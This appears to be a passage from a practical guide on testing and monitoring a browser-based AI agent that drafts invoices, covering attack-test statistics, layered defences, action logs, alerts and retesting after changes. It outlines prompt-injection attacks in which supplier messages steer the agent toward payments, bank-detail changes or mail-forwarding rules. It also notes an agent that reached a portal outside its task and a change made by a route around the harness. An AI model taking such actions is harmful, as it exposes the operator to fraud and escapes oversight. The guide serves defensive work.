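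Hossen's gate rejected the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 4.2%. At a true failure rate of 4.2%, 70 independent runs would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.958<sup>70</sup> ≈ 0.05).

| Independent attack runs, none successful | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
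| 70 | 4.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers for all but the smallest tests. But ten repeats of each of seven messages don't count as 70 independent runs, because repeats of a message share any weakness in how the tester wrote it. Hagverdiyev therefore treats each scenario as one unit and keeps its repeats together in the statistics.

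These limits matter most for probabilistic defences. If code at books.example refuses every payment from a draft-only account, repeating the same request 3,000 times adds little. Testers learn more by trying each route to a payment once, including recurring bills, bulk actions and any mobile version of the site.

Several layers can greatly reduce the risk, but multiplying their failure rates may underestimate the risk that remains. Suppose a content classifier misses 10% of hostile messages and an action reviewer misses 10% of the resulting actions. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same messages defeat both checks, 10% do. Two language models that read the same screenshot could easily share a weakness.

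An operator can't assume that a safeguard will stop the same share of attacks with different models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the older safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 10.8%, a reduction of about a fifth. For Opus 4.5, they cut the rate by only a twentieth, a difference small enough to be chance.

A draft-only account and a classifier are likely to fail for different reasons. New wording can defeat the classifier, while the account limit fails if an administrator assigns the wrong role. Because a wrong role removes that protection against every attack, the company should check the account's role directly before each batch.

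### Logs and alerts

A passed test shows how the system behaved on the day of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment evaluations that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company using the agent also needs a record of what the agent does with real invoices.

For each action, the harness should record the time, the batch, the address, the proposed action, the decision and the rule behind it, and what the service did. Once per batch, it should also record the versions of the model, browser and policy. The log must leave out passwords, codes and cookies (see the section on credentials). OpenAI monitors the full activity of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, including their written reasoning, but a small company can do much of what it needs with the action log alone.

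Operators should record blocked actions even though they caused no harm. If the agent tries to open the payment page after reading a supplier's message, the message may have misled it. Operators who count only completed harm would miss this until one of the limits failed.

The log should also be able to mark a change whose outcome is unknown. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a control system for business agents that records a change as "Unknown" if it can't establish whether the change took effect. If the reply gets lost, the system looks for evidence of the first attempt instead of sending the request again. If the invoice agent loses the reply after clicking "Save draft", it should search for that invoice number at books.example, because clicking again could create a duplicate bill.

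Some events need an immediate alert:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The browser or another program connects to a host it hasn't used before | Pause the batch and find out which page or message led there |
| The agent proposes a payment, a change to bank details or a mail-forwarding rule | End the session and keep the message it had just read |
| The harness refuses three actions in a row | Pause and ask the bookkeeper |
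| The service shows a change that the harness didn't record | Disable the account and look for a route around the harness |
| The number of new drafts exceeds the number of invoices | Stop saving drafts and compare the two lists |

The first alert is especially valuable. In another 2026 case, OpenAI was late to discover that its agent had access to an Australian Medicare portal. The invoice task needs only two sites and a few background hosts, so an unfamiliar destination is easy to recognise. The alert should cover both blocked and allowed connections.

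An alert based on suspicious wording will be wrong much more often. Suppose the inbox receives 2,000 messages a year, two of them hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile messages while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The classifier would raise about 20 false alarms for every two real ones. The company can review those flags in a weekly batch and reserve interruptions for events that should never happen in this task.

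The bookkeeper can also spot trouble while the agent works. Anthropic advises users to stop a task if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics, opens unexpected sites or requests sensitive information. The bookkeeper needs a way to stop the session without relying on the agent, such as a button in the harness or on the service's account management page.

The company should rehearse revocation, because an agent that acts every five seconds can take 360 actions in half an hour. It can give the test agent a dummy session, raise an alert and time how long someone takes to end the session at both services. It should repeat the exercise with the usual administrator absent. The earlier revocation checklist covers the access that remains after a session ends.

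### Testing again after changes

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the browser, the extension, the harness, the policy or an account's role, and whenever either website changes its layout. KedgeFlow ties each authorised action to a particular version of the tool's description, so an update can't silently change what someone has already approved. An operator can similarly make the harness stop if the model or browser version differs from the one last tested.

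Cloud products may change without the company that uses them installing an update. According to *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection With Automated Red Teaming*, OpenAI trained an automated attacker to search for multi-step attacks and paired it with a rapid response loop for new defences. Such changes should generally help, but a stricter filter could also start to block ordinary invoices. A short monthly test would catch unannounced changes.

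A full test after every small update would take too long, so a fixed set of about 60 runs is a practical compromise for the invoice task:

- 20 ordinary invoices with harmless text, including a duplicate, a foreign currency and a missing due date
- 20 attacks from different scenarios, divided among the three placements that Seip and colleagues use
- 10 authorised actions, such as archiving a batch or sending an approved reply
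- 10 runs that change one detail of an authorised action

The scripts that attempt prohibited actions don't need a model, so they can run separately. Zverev and colleagues estimated that an unprotected agent costs $0.17 to $0.66 per task, so 60 runs would cost roughly $10 to $40 in model calls. The staff time to check the results will probably cost more, though code can compare most drafts with the expected values.

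Even if all 20 attacks fail, the true success rate could be almost 14%, so the routine set can reveal a large change from the previous version but can't establish that the agent is safe. Before a major change, such as a new model or permission to send mail, the company should run several hundred attacks and have someone adapt them to the current defences. It should keep some of these attacks out of the routine set, because if it repeatedly adjusts the limits to stop the same 20 attacks, the test will eventually measure only how well the limits stop those attacks.
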